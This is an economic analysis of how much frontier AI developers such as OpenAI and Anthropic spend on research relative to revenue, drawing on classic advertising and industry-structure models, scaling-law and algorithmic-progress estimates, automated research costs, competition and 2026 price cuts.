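A company that sets research spending at 55% of next year's expected revenue spends 165% of this year's revenue if it expects revenue to triple, and 83% if it expects growth of 50%. Research spending therefore falls as a share of revenue when the company expects growth to slow. An unexpected slowdown has the opposite effect. If the company budgets for revenue to triple but it grows by only 50%, the research costs 110% of the new year's revenue instead of 55%, before any spending on the following generation of models.

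Anthropic, by contrast, has had unexpectedly high revenue. All of its computing in 2025, for research and customers together, cost about $7.4 billion, less than 15% of the revenue it is likely to earn in 2026. Anthropic orders most of its computing capacity a year or more ahead, so the research that unexpected revenue encourages comes well after the revenue. Brookhart and colleagues expect Anthropic to use its high margins to invest further in new models. If it does, its research spending could rise as a share of revenue for several quarters while revenue is still growing quickly.

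## The returns to further research spending

Whether Anthropic gains by reinvesting its high margins in research depends on how much revenue the extra research brings in. Robert Dorfman and Peter Steiner derived the standard economic rule for how much to spend in 1954. They derived it for advertising, which resembles research in that a company pays for it in the hope of selling more. Applied to research, the rule depends only on the profit margin on extra sales and how much sales respond to research.

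### The most profitable research budget

Let p be the share of an extra dollar of revenue that a company keeps after serving the customer and making the sale. Revenue V depends on research spending D, so:

profit = p × V − D

If p is 50%, an extra dollar of research has to bring in $2 of revenue to pay for itself. Each further dollar usually brings in less than the one before, and the company makes the most profit by stopping at the dollar that just breaks even:

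p × (extra V ÷ extra D) = 1

Multiplying both sides by D ÷ V turns the right-hand side into research intensity. The left-hand side becomes p times e, where e is the percentage by which revenue rises when research rises by 1%. Economists call e an elasticity, and "responsiveness" is a plainer name for it. The result is the Dorfman–Steiner condition:

R = p × e

With a margin of 50% and a responsiveness of 0.5, the most profitable research intensity is 25%.

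Responsiveness measures the effect of a small change in the research budget, which can differ greatly from the value of the whole budget. If a company's models already do everything its customers will pay for, its responsiveness can be near zero even though all its sales depend on its research.

When sales and administrative costs grow in step with revenue, p equals the self-funding level. If responsiveness is also below 1, as it normally is with diminishing returns, the best ratio is below the self-funding level, and the company can pay for all of its research itself. OpenAI's self-funding level was negative in 2025, yet it spent 147% of its revenue on research. Either it was spending far too much or the rule leaves out something important, most obviously time.

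### Research that builds up and wears out

The basic rule assumes that research spending earns revenue only in the year it is spent. In 1962, Marc Nerlove and Kenneth Arrow removed that assumption for advertising by treating it as a stock of goodwill that a company builds up and that gradually fades. The same reasoning works for research. Let K be the dollar value of a company's stock of useful methods, data and models. Each year the stock loses a share w of its value, the obsolescence rate, as the company or its rivals release better or cheaper models.

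An extra dollar in the stock adds e × V ÷ K to yearly revenue, where e is now the response of revenue to the stock, and the company keeps p of that. The income shrinks by w a year as the research ages. Investors also value later income less, at a yearly discount rate i. An income that loses value at a combined rate of i + w is worth its first-year amount divided by i + w, so the company should build up its stock until:

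p × e × (V ÷ K) ÷ (i + w) = 1

If revenue and the stock both grow at a steady rate n, research spending has to replace what wears out and also pay for the growth, so D = (n + w) × K. Combining the two equations gives:

R = p × e × (n + w) ÷ (i + w)

Here n is a rate such as 10%, unlike the growth factors in the earlier formulas.

A hypothetical company has $100 million of revenue, a margin of 50%, a responsiveness of 0.5, growth of 10%, a discount rate of 15% and an obsolescence rate of 35%. Its best research stock is $50 million. Each year it spends $17.5 million replacing obsolete research and $5 million enlarging the stock, for a total of $22.5 million, or 22.5% of revenue. An extra dollar of stock would add $1 to yearly revenue and 50 cents to yearly profit. Dividing that 50 cents by the combined discount and obsolescence rate of 50% gives $1, which is what the extra stock cost.

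With an obsolescence rate of 5%, the same company would hold a larger stock, $125 million, but spend only $18.75 million a year on it. Faster obsolescence therefore raises research intensity in this formula if responsiveness stays the same.

The formula requires growth below the discount rate. If profits grow faster than that forever, their total discounted value is infinite, and a company can't use it to rank plans. The condition also makes the fraction smaller than 1, so the best ratio is lower than in the basic rule. The formula describes a mature company growing at perhaps 10% a year, as in older research-heavy industries, rather than one whose revenue triples.

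### What OpenAI's 2025 budget assumed

For a fast-growing company, it is safer to count revenue over a fixed number of years. Suppose research in 2025 affects revenue in 2026, and in 2027 with 35% of the effect gone. Then:

R = p × e × [2026 revenue ÷ (1 + i) + (1 − w) × 2027 revenue ÷ (1 + i)²] ÷ 2025 revenue

The next table uses OpenAI's expected revenue of $35 billion for 2026 and its forecast of $105 billion for 2027. It assumes a 35% margin, as in the earlier scenarios, and a 15% discount rate. The last column gives the responsiveness at which spending 147% of revenue in 2025 was the most profitable choice.

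| Revenue counted (illustrative) | Responsiveness needed |
|---|---|
| 2026 only | 1.8 |
| 2026 and 2027, as forecast | 0.67 |
| 2026 and 2027, with 2027 at half the forecast | 0.97 |

A responsiveness of 0.67 is plausible, but 1.8 is hard to believe. Much of the case for the 2025 budget therefore depended on revenue that was two years away and on the research still being useful by then.

OpenAI's record allows only a crude check, because we can't observe what its revenue would have been with a smaller research budget. Its research spending grew 2.46-fold in 2025, and its revenue should grow about 2.7-fold in 2026. If research caused all of the revenue growth, responsiveness was about 1.1. Marketing and the spread of existing models certainly caused some of that growth, which on its own would make 1.1 too high. But without new models OpenAI might have lost customers to rivals, so the effect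 of research could have been larger than the growth in revenue.

Research raises revenue by improving models, which customers then pay more for. Researchers have measured in some detail how research improves models, but there is little public evidence on how much more customers pay as a result.

### What more computing buys

Developers first train a language model by having it predict text, a stage called pretraining. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 paper by researchers at OpenAI, found that loss falls with training compute C according to a power law, with an exponent of about 0.05:

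loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing lowers a model's loss by about 11%, and each further 11% reduction takes another tenfold increase. If the first improvement costs $10 million, the second costs $100 million and the third $1 billion. Returns in loss therefore diminish steeply, but they are a poor guide to returns in revenue, because a small reduction in loss can determine whether a program the model writes runs or fails.

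New methods can interrupt the decline in returns for a while. The reasoning methods behind GPT-5 applied to a stage of training that had cost about a hundredth as much as pretraining. According to Epoch AI, tripling spending on that stage became at least as useful as tripling spending on pretraining, so returns were very high because the stage was so cheap. By one estimate Epoch AI cites, developers could scale it up tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would cost as much as pretraining after eight months, and tripling it would then roughly double the cost of the whole run. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected such growth to last little more than a year.

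### How fast better algorithms cut costs

Better algorithms let a company reach the same performance with less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues (December 2025), estimated that the computing needed falls about sixfold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that it had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or fallen 2.8-fold a year. It also found that growth in computing had contributed more to progress than better algorithms had.

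By contrast, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. At the chip price and utilisation that Denain and Wu use as an example, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $220 million, little more than 1% of Anthropic's $18.8 billion computing bill for the first nine months of 2026.

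Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true if companies use most of their research compute to discover better algorithms rather than to train the final model.

Experiments on small models give much lower estimates than sixfold. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of publicly known training methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold over the period, and better model design and training methods improved it 3.7-fold, for a combined gain of about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. With data and model size held fixed, *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* estimates a gain of about 1.6-fold a year, based on a public competition to train a small model as fast as possible.

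| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | AI models compared across benchmarks | about 6-fold |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Language models, 2012–2023 | about 2.8-fold |
| Patel and Han | Small models, public methods and data, 2019–2025 | about 1.9-fold |
| *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* | Small models, fixed data and size | about 1.6-fold |

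Much of the disagreement comes from what each study holds fixed. Excluding data leaves out what Patel and Han found to be the larger source of progress, although they suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models. Small experiments also miss methods that are worthwhile only at scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that saves 10% at a small scale and makes a very large run four times as efficient.

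This dependence on scale makes it hard to separate the contributions of algorithms and computing. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. At the 2025 scale they might have been only 2.5 times as efficient, and the difference appears only because the company also bought more computing.

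Davidson uses such figures to estimate a ratio that is close to the first half of responsiveness:

returns to research = growth in algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth in research inputs

The ratio of efficiency growth to growth in research inputs is 1 if both grow at the same exponential rate. Davidson is interested in whether AI systems could keep accelerating their own improvement on a fixed stock of chips, which many models predict if the ratio is high enough. For a company's budget, the ratio indicates how much technical progress an extra 1% of research produces. Even if everyone agreed on the inputs, one estimate of efficiency growth in the table could give a ratio 3.8 times as high as another (log 6 ÷ log 1.6).

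### The acceleration in pretraining

In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The record goes back to GPT-3.5, with every model measured on the same private sample of OpenAI's code. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, analysed the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It fitted two straight lines to the loss and found a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast, whereas standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown.

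As Raschka points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the data contradict the view that pretraining had stopped improving, but they don't show that research has become seven times as productive. A pseudonymous LessWrong commentator, gw, offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research in one model around March 2026, and used computing capacity for which it had previously lacked a working method. The five or six months between that model and the later ones are long enough for another large training run.

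If gw is right, the yearly rate since February overstates the return to current research, and the earlier rate understated it. OpenAI spent $27 billion on research in 2024 and 2025 while this measure barely moved, and some of that spending produced results only in 2026. The delay would also help explain why a company might spend more than its revenue for two years with little visible progress in its base models.

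Pretraining loss is also a limited measure. Kaplan notes that it doesn't depend on the later reinforcement learning stage, but customers pay for the finished model. OpenAI improved its finished models considerably during the years when its pretraining loss fell slowly.

### When cheaper progress raises a research budget

A method that halves the cost of progress can lower research intensity, raise it or leave it unchanged. For example, suppose a company follows the basic rule, with revenue of $100 million, research spending of $25 million, a margin of 50% and a responsiveness of 0.5. Its engineers then double the progress it gets from each research dollar.

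If the company only needs to reach a fixed goal, such as a model that handles a certain kind of paperwork, it can now do so for $12.5 million. Revenue stays at $100 million, so research intensity falls by half.

If revenue stays as responsive to better models as before, the most profitable research budget doubles to $50 million, because each dollar now earns more, and revenue doubles to $200 million. Research intensity stays at 25% because it depends on margin and responsiveness, which haven't changed. Cheaper progress raises the ratio only if it makes revenue more responsive to research, raises the margin or increases the revenue growth the company expects.

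OpenAI's behaviour looks more like the case of the growing budget. GPT-5 needed less training compute than GPT-4.5, but the company's total research computing grew in the same year. More direct evidence comes from August 2026, when OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. According to the company's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing used for reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59% in the following week, while the amount used on other models rose by 17%. The increase offset about 85% of the decline, so researchers had other uses ready for most of the computing.

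That was a single week with a fixed number of chips, so it doesn't show that OpenAI would have bought more chips. It does suggest that the company still had many worthwhile experiments to run. Patel and Han give a technical reason to expect this to continue. They say better model designs may have helped mainly by preventing failures in very large training runs, which made it possible to use much more computing. Improvements of that kind make an additional dollar of computing more useful instead of replacing it.

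A safety agreement could instead lead companies to spend less on pretraining as methods become cheaper. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits on pretraining loss and commit not to cross each one until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. A cheaper method would then only reduce the cost of reaching the current limit. Companies might still move the savings to other kinds of research, as OpenAI's researchers did with their chips.

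### What automated research costs

AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment, running it and correcting errors. By mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and one in ten used more than $7,000. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), put the median at $2,400. The increase fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that some researchers used up to $23,000 a day.

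At list prices, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. OpenAI's own cost is lower because list prices include a margin. If serving a model costs 40% to 64% of its price, as the earlier estimates for OpenAI imply, the agents cost $240,000 to $384,000 per researcher each year. For every thousand researchers at the median level of use, that is about $0.2 billion to $0.4 billion a year, or 1% to 2% of OpenAI's research spending in 2025. The heaviest users spend many times the median, which raises the average, but agents probably still account for a modest part of the budget.

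That could change quickly. If agent use doubled every month for five more months, a thousand researchers would use $19 billion worth of AI a year at list prices, as much as OpenAI's entire research budget in 2025. Long before then, the company would have to slow that growth, take computing from experiments and customers, or increase its research budget.

### The argument that automation keeps research intensity high

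Anthropic has staked much of its future on automated research. Mowshowitz reads the company's share filing as a business plan centered on "closing the loop", in which AI systems improve their successors. The filing also warns that Anthropic will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that AI systems have already begun to automate more of their own development.

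The argument that this will keep research intensity high needs four premises:

1. AI agents can do a growing share of research work.
2. A company can get more of that work by paying for more computing.
3. The extra work improves models fast enough to make up for discoveries becoming harder.
4. Better models earn enough extra revenue to justify the spending.

If all four hold, companies have reason to put a large share of their revenue into research even after growth slows.

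There is strong support for the premise that agents can do more of the work. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed about 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. People still direct much of the work. OpenAI reported in September that more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention, and that agents did very little high-level planning.

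**Money can buy more research labour.** A company that wants twice as many expert researchers has to find them and outbid rivals for them, but it can run twice as many AI agents as soon as it has the chips. Before June, agents at OpenAI's research organisation worked fewer hours than people, but by mid-August the organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

A simple model shows why this could raise research intensity. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

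software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With a fixed number of researchers, 1% more research compute yields 0.45% more progress. Adding 1% more AI labour as well raises the gain to 1%. Suppose a mature company has a 50% margin and a responsiveness of 0.4 when it can add only compute. With the growth, discount and obsolescence rates of the earlier example, its best research intensity is 18%. If it can also add AI labour, its responsiveness rises to about 0.89 and its best research intensity to 40%. The increase comes from expanding both inputs together, and cheaper research alone wouldn't have caused it.

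Running more agents on the same problem also has diminishing returns. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from 2024, the agents of the time did better than human experts on small time budgets and worse on large ones.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence that extra work speeds up progress. It found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. According to Tadepalli, METR attributed 80% of the speedup to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, and METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

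Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more labour it would take to double the pace of progress in AI capabilities. Capabilities depend on both algorithms and training compute, so if only algorithms speed up, they have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and computing grows no faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four- to ninefold. Discoveries also become harder as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings the estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold.

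Ten times the labour yields only twice the progress, so returns diminish steeply. Spending at that rate is affordable only if AI labour is much cheaper than human labour. According to Cotra, the speedup also has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace.

Automation may not have caused the acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's progress also doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models but agents were still too weak to help much. Anthropic's single doubling, in late 2025, could have come from the same improvement, made a year later. In that case, a new method made research more productive for a time, and the doubling is weak evidence that automation has a lasting effect.

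None of this evidence measures revenue, so it doesn't show whether better models pay for the research. A company could double its technical progress and still not raise its revenue if customers were content with last year's model at a lower price, or if rivals had improved just as much. Anthropic's warning about losing to rivals concerns sales it might lose, and preventing that loss can justify research spending even when the research adds nothing to current revenue.

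### The objection from computing bottlenecks

Agents can design an experiment in minutes, but a training run may still need a thousand chips for a week. If each experiment takes a fixed amount of computing, faster researchers soon spend their time waiting for results. In the extreme case, ten times the labour with the same chips produces no extra progress. Under Greenblatt's less pessimistic formula, it produces about 3.5 times as much progress (10^0.55). OpenAI called compute a "gating factor" in its September report and said it may become more important as other bottlenecks diminish.

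Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strictest version of the objection, since more labour sped up progress without hitting a compute limit. He still considers a later bottleneck plausible. But the doubling is a weak test, because Anthropic's compute wasn't fixed. Its quarterly compute bill grew 4.8-fold between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, partly because of higher prices and more customers. Tadepalli argues that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong incentive to expand research compute in proportion. Allowing for that expansion, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

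A bottleneck would affect budgets differently depending on whether companies could buy more chips. If they could, they would spend less on additional agents and more on experiments, and total research spending might well rise. Tadepalli's incentive is an example of this case. In Greenblatt's formula, ten times the effective labour makes an extra chip-hour of experiments worth about 3.5 times as much. If companies couldn't buy more chips, extra money would mostly raise chip prices. Research would then respond less to spending, which would lower the most profitable ratio of research spending to revenue, even though higher chip prices would make existing research more expensive.

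Anthropic's accounts show that automation doesn't necessarily keep the ratio high. In the year METR examined, the company's research sped up and its agents took on more of the work, but its compute spending fell from 148% to 58% of revenue because revenue grew twelvefold. Automation could still slow the decline, or reverse it once revenue grows more slowly, but only if research remains productive enough to justify budgets that grow as fast as sales.

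## Competition and the short commercial life of models

Competition could push research budgets up as fast as sales even if extra research brought no new money into the AI market as a whole. If Anthropic releases a better coding model, OpenAI has to improve its own or lose programmers who use it, so each company's research partly cancels out the other's. As the market grows, each company can justify spending more to win the same share, because one percent of a $400 billion market is worth four times as much as one percent of a $100 billion market.

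### Why a growing market can draw in more research

The economist John Sutton built a general theory around this kind of escalation. It concerns sunk costs, which a company can't recover if it leaves an industry. Some are exogenous, meaning that technology determines the amount, as with the smallest efficient factory. Others, such as advertising and research, are endogenous, meaning that the company chooses how much to spend. A larger market has room for more companies when sunk costs are exogenous. When they are endogenous, the leaders may respond to a larger market by spending more, and new companies can't afford to match them.

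Sheldon (2008), in *The Biotechnology Sector*, sets out a simple version of the model. Customers spend a total of S a year, and N equal companies divide the market. Each has revenue of S ÷ N and, in this model, a gross profit of S ÷ N². Companies keep entering until that profit only just covers the sunk cost F:

S ÷ N² = F

If all of the sunk cost is research, dividing F by revenue gives a research intensity of 1 ÷ N. The next table applies this formula to an invented market that grows fourfold.

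| Illustrative result | Original market | Larger market, fixed research cost | Larger market, escalating research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' spending ($ billion) | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Companies | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Revenue per company ($ billion) | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Research per company ($ billion) | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Research intensity | 20% | 10% | 20% |

With a fixed research cost, growth halves research intensity. With escalation, research quadruples along with revenue and the ratio doesn't move.

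The number of companies that remain depends on how fast the returns to research diminish. In the model, multiplying a product's quality by x multiplies the research cost by roughly x^γ, and in a very large market N approaches the solution of:

N + 1 ÷ N − 2 = γ ÷ 2

If doubling quality takes about 23 times as much research (γ = 4.5), four companies remain and each spends 25% of its revenue on research. If it takes about 84 times as much (γ = 6.4), five remain and each spends 20%. Companies spend a smaller share when quality is harder to improve, because they gain less by outspending one another.

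R&D spending escalates only if research raises what customers will pay and a company that improves one product can win customers from other products, either because the products are close substitutes or because the same research improves several of them. Otherwise an industry can split into specialties, each with its own small leader. *The Decline and Fall of the European Film Industry* (Bakker, 2003) reports that Sutton found such a split among makers of flow meters.

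Bakker's example is American film in the 1910s, where both conditions held. Films had been short and cheap until some companies began making long features with famous actors. Fox's yearly spending on production rose from $92,000 in 1914 to $4 million in 1917, adjusted for inflation. Paramount spent 52% of its rental income on production in the first half of 1919. European companies kept making films but didn't match this spending. They had supplied about half of the films released in the United States before 1910, but had about 5% of the market by the end of the First World War. The surviving figures are sparse, and industry-wide data show a steadier ratio of production spending to revenue than the accounts of individual studios.

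AI models seem to meet Sutton's conditions fairly well. One general model can write code, draft contracts and analyse data, so the same research improves many products. Switching is also easy, because programmers can try a rival's model on their own code by changing a setting (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). But AI developers can often reproduce a competitor's advance within months, whereas copyright stopped rival studios from copying a film.

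Sutton's theory can't explain how high the ratio of research spending to revenue has been. One principle in *Technology and Market Structure* (Sutton, 2001) is that companies don't pursue loss-making strategies, so research spending can't exceed gross profit in a settled industry. OpenAI spent 147% of its revenue on research in 2025, when its gross margin was 43%. The theory does explain why the ratio might stop falling at a substantial level once outside money runs short, rather than shrinking toward zero as the market grows.

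Recovering research costs also requires that companies keep some power over prices. If their products were identical and they competed only on price, a second company could never recover those costs. In 2024, the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural Network Effects* compared AI developers to this textbook case, citing observers who thought the leading laboratories barely covered their variable costs. That description no longer fits Anthropic, which earned about $6.80 for every dollar it spent on computing for customers in the first half of 2026.

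### When competition discourages research

More competition can also reduce research, because a company has less reason to innovate if rivals will quickly compete away the profit. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) presents a model in which competition can increase or reduce research. In the model, a company's incentive to innovate depends on the difference between its profit before and after it innovates.

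Suppose two companies with equally good models each make a profit of $2 billion a year, and either could make $10 billion by pulling ahead. Pulling ahead is worth $8 billion a year. If a price war cuts the profit of matched companies to nothing and the leader's to $9 billion, pulling ahead is worth $9 billion, so both companies have more reason to do research. A third company that is behind and earns nothing has less reason to do research, because catching up would no longer earn it $2 billion a year. If the leader's profit instead falls to $5 billion, because customers can get something nearly as good for less, even the matched companies have less reason to invest than before the price war.

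Aghion and colleagues tested the model on 311 companies listed in London, in 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how thin an industry's profit margins were. Innovation rose with competition until margins fell to about 5%, after which innovation declined, forming an upside-down U. Because innovation can itself change competition, they also used privatisations, European trade reforms and antitrust rulings as outside causes of tougher competition, and found the same pattern.

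That finding is based on patents. When Aghion and colleagues used research spending instead, they found the same shape, but it wasn't statistically significant. Few British companies had to report research spending before 1990, so the sample was much smaller.

Later studies disagree. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) cites work that found a negative relationship in American data and a positive one in Spanish data. It concludes that the upside-down U has held up "reasonably well" and that the relationship is more often positive than negative. Griffith also co-wrote the 2005 study, so this isn't a fully independent verdict.

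AI companies are hard to place on the curve. OpenAI's operating loss of 160% of revenue in 2025 would put it far beyond the most competitive industry in the British data, but much of that loss was research spending, which is what the curve is meant to explain. The gap between rivals is more informative. OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly released models of similar ability within weeks of each other, and in theory, competition increases research when rivals are this close. It should reduce research at developers that are well behind.

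### Whether GPT-5 repaid its research

*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), published by Epoch AI, is the most detailed public attempt to work out whether a model pays for itself. It covers the four months from August to December 2025 when GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship. Because OpenAI doesn't report revenue by model, the paper counts all of the company's revenue from that period. Its estimates, revised in March 2026, include the cost of answering free users.

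| Item | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 6 |
| Inference | 4 |
| Staff who ran and supported the products | 1 |
| Sales and marketing | 0.5 |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | 0.2 |
| Research in the four months before launch | about 5 |

Gross profit was about $2 billion, which roughly covered OpenAI's other running costs. Microsoft's 20% share of revenue, about $1.2 billion, then resulted in a loss. The staff figure is uncertain because it depends on the assumption that 40% of employees' pay, most of it in shares, was for running products and the rest for research.

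The research figure is harder to defend. Sevilla and colleagues counted all of OpenAI's research spending between the release of its o3 model in April and the launch of GPT-5 in August. That leaves out earlier work on reasoning models, without which GPT-5 wouldn't have existed, and includes experiments that may be useful only for GPT-6. On these numbers, GPT-5's gross profit covered about 40% of the research spending. They present the comparison as an illustration.

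According to OpenAI's audited accounts, which leaked three months after the revision, research in 2025 cost $19.2 billion, not the $15 billion that Sevilla and colleagues had estimated. Four months of it would therefore cost closer to $6.4 billion. The audited gross margin was also higher, which would raise gross profit to about $2.6 billion, still about 40% of the research cost.

The shortfall depends mostly on how long the model stayed ahead of its competitors. At $1.5 billion of revenue a month, $5 billion of research spending equals 83% of four months' revenue but only 28% of a year's. With a gross margin of one-third, GPT-5's gross profit would have taken ten months to cover that spending. According to Sevilla and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5's base model within three months.

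Flagship models have since been replaced even faster. Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026 and Opus 5.5 sixty days later. By the company's account, Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Fable 5.1, which it had launched three weeks earlier at two and a half times the price. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after a week because it performed poorly. New releases limit how long a company can charge a premium for any one model, though the earlier research keeps some value because the next model usually builds on it.

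### Profitable models and loss-making companies

The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, have both argued that each model earns back its own research costs and that their companies lose money only because the next model costs so much more. The arithmetic is sound, as the next table illustrates. Every model in it returns twice its research cost as gross profit in the following year. Each new model costs three times as much as the last until the fifth year, when the research budget stops growing.

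| Year (illustrative, $ billion) | Gross profit from last year's model | Research on next year's model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | −3 |
| 4 | 18 | 27 | −9 |
| 5 | 54 | 27 | +27 |

Let q be the gross profit that a dollar of last year's research brings in this year. As before, m is gross margin and r is the growth factor of research spending. Then:

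R = m × r ÷ q

With a margin of 50%, research intensity is 75% in the fourth year and 25% in the fifth. The models are equally profitable in both years, so the change comes entirely from the growth rate of the research budget.

Whether q is above 1 depends on the company. OpenAI's gross profit in 2025 was $5.57 billion, or 71% of its 2024 research spending. It expects $35 billion of revenue in 2026, which at the same margin would yield about $15 billion of gross profit, or 78% of its 2025 research spending. So OpenAI has not recovered its research spending within a year, though it might within two.

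Anthropic appears to have earned back what it spent on research in 2025. That research cost at most about $7.6 billion, the total of all its expenses that year other than serving customers. Press accounts of its serving costs imply that in the first half of 2026 it had $13.9 billion of revenue left after serving customers, and $10.7 billion after also paying for sales, marketing and partnerships. Research done in early 2026 contributed to some of that revenue, but the margin is wide enough that Amodei's claim looks right for this period.

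The argument's weakness is that it treats the next model as optional. A company that stopped research in the fifth year of the table would save $27 billion, but it would keep its $54 billion of gross profit only as long as customers had no better alternative. Some part of the research budget is therefore a cost of keeping existing revenue, like replacing worn-out machines, and not an investment in growth. Nobody outside these companies knows how large that part is. The steady-state formula from the previous section represents it by the obsolescence rate, and GPT-5's four-month commercial life suggests that this rate is very high.

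The objection applies more to a single company than to the industry. If money ran short everywhere and nobody could train a better model, every company could keep selling the one it had. Each company needs to do so much research to keep its customers mainly because its competitors are doing research too.

### Imitation and price cuts

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable chips can run the models. The best open-weight models are Chinese and remain some months behind the best closed ones. Many cloud companies can offer the same open-weight model, so competition pushes its price down toward the cost of running it. Developers of closed models can therefore charge high prices mainly for work that open-weight models can't yet do well, and only for the months it takes those models to catch up.

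In April 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V4 Flash at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. OpenAI announced a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in June at $1 and $6. Five weeks later, it cut both prices by 80%. According to Woolf, a chart OpenAI published with the cut implied that Luna would otherwise have offered worse value than another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro.

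OpenAI was also trying to win customers back from Anthropic. In June, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was considering steep price cuts before Anthropic could make similar ones (cited in Bonggolto, 2026, *OpenAI could cut ChatGPT prices to win you over from Claude*). A month later, Chang (2026) reported in *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war* that Altman had a 75% cut in mind.

Prices fell about that far. Coding agents reread the whole conversation at every step, and companies charge a lower, "cached" rate for text the model has already processed. Woolf estimates that such text makes up 96% to 99% of the agents' token use. The last column of the table assumes 97% cached input, 2% new input and 1% output.

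| Models and dates in 2026 | Output price per million tokens | Cached input price per million tokens | Change in cost for a coding agent (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (June) to GPT-6 Luna (September) | $6.00 to $0.50 | $0.10 to $0.01 | −91% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June) to GPT-6.1 Sol (September) | $30 to $10 | $0.50 to $0.10 | −73% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) to Opus 5.5 (September) | $25 to $20 | $0.50 to $0.20 | −43% |
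| Claude Fable 5 (June) to Fable 5.1 (September) | $50, unchanged | $1.00 to $0.25 | −44% |

A price cut immediately raises research spending as a share of revenue if customers don't use more. Suppose a company has $100 of sales, a serving cost of $15 and a research budget of $50. If it halves its prices and usage stays the same, research goes from 50% of revenue to 100%, and gross profit falls from $85 to $35. Customers would have to use about 2.4 times as much to restore the original gross profit. A company with OpenAI's 2025 costs, about $64 of inference for every $100 of sales, would lose money on every request after the same price cut.

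Both companies say that their newer models are cheaper to run and that they are passing on the savings. If price and serving cost both halve, gross margin doesn't change, but usage has to double to restore gross profit. Usage has grown a lot. At Vercel, a cloud company that routes developers' requests to many models, the average price per token in October was 43% of its April level, yet total spending had risen. Usage must therefore have grown more than 2.3-fold, though some of that may reflect Vercel's own growth.

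The price cuts and discounts that Nolan reports cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Without them, its compute bill would have been 56% of third-quarter revenue instead of 58%, so they explain about two of the ten percentage points by which that share rose. The fourth quarter will be a harder test, because Opus 5.5 went on sale only nine days before the third quarter ended.

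Some observers expect the pressure to last. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, who argues that the price war is making it harder for both companies to profit from their models. Kharazian says that optimistic investors assume better models will command higher prices, but that technology markets don't usually work that way.

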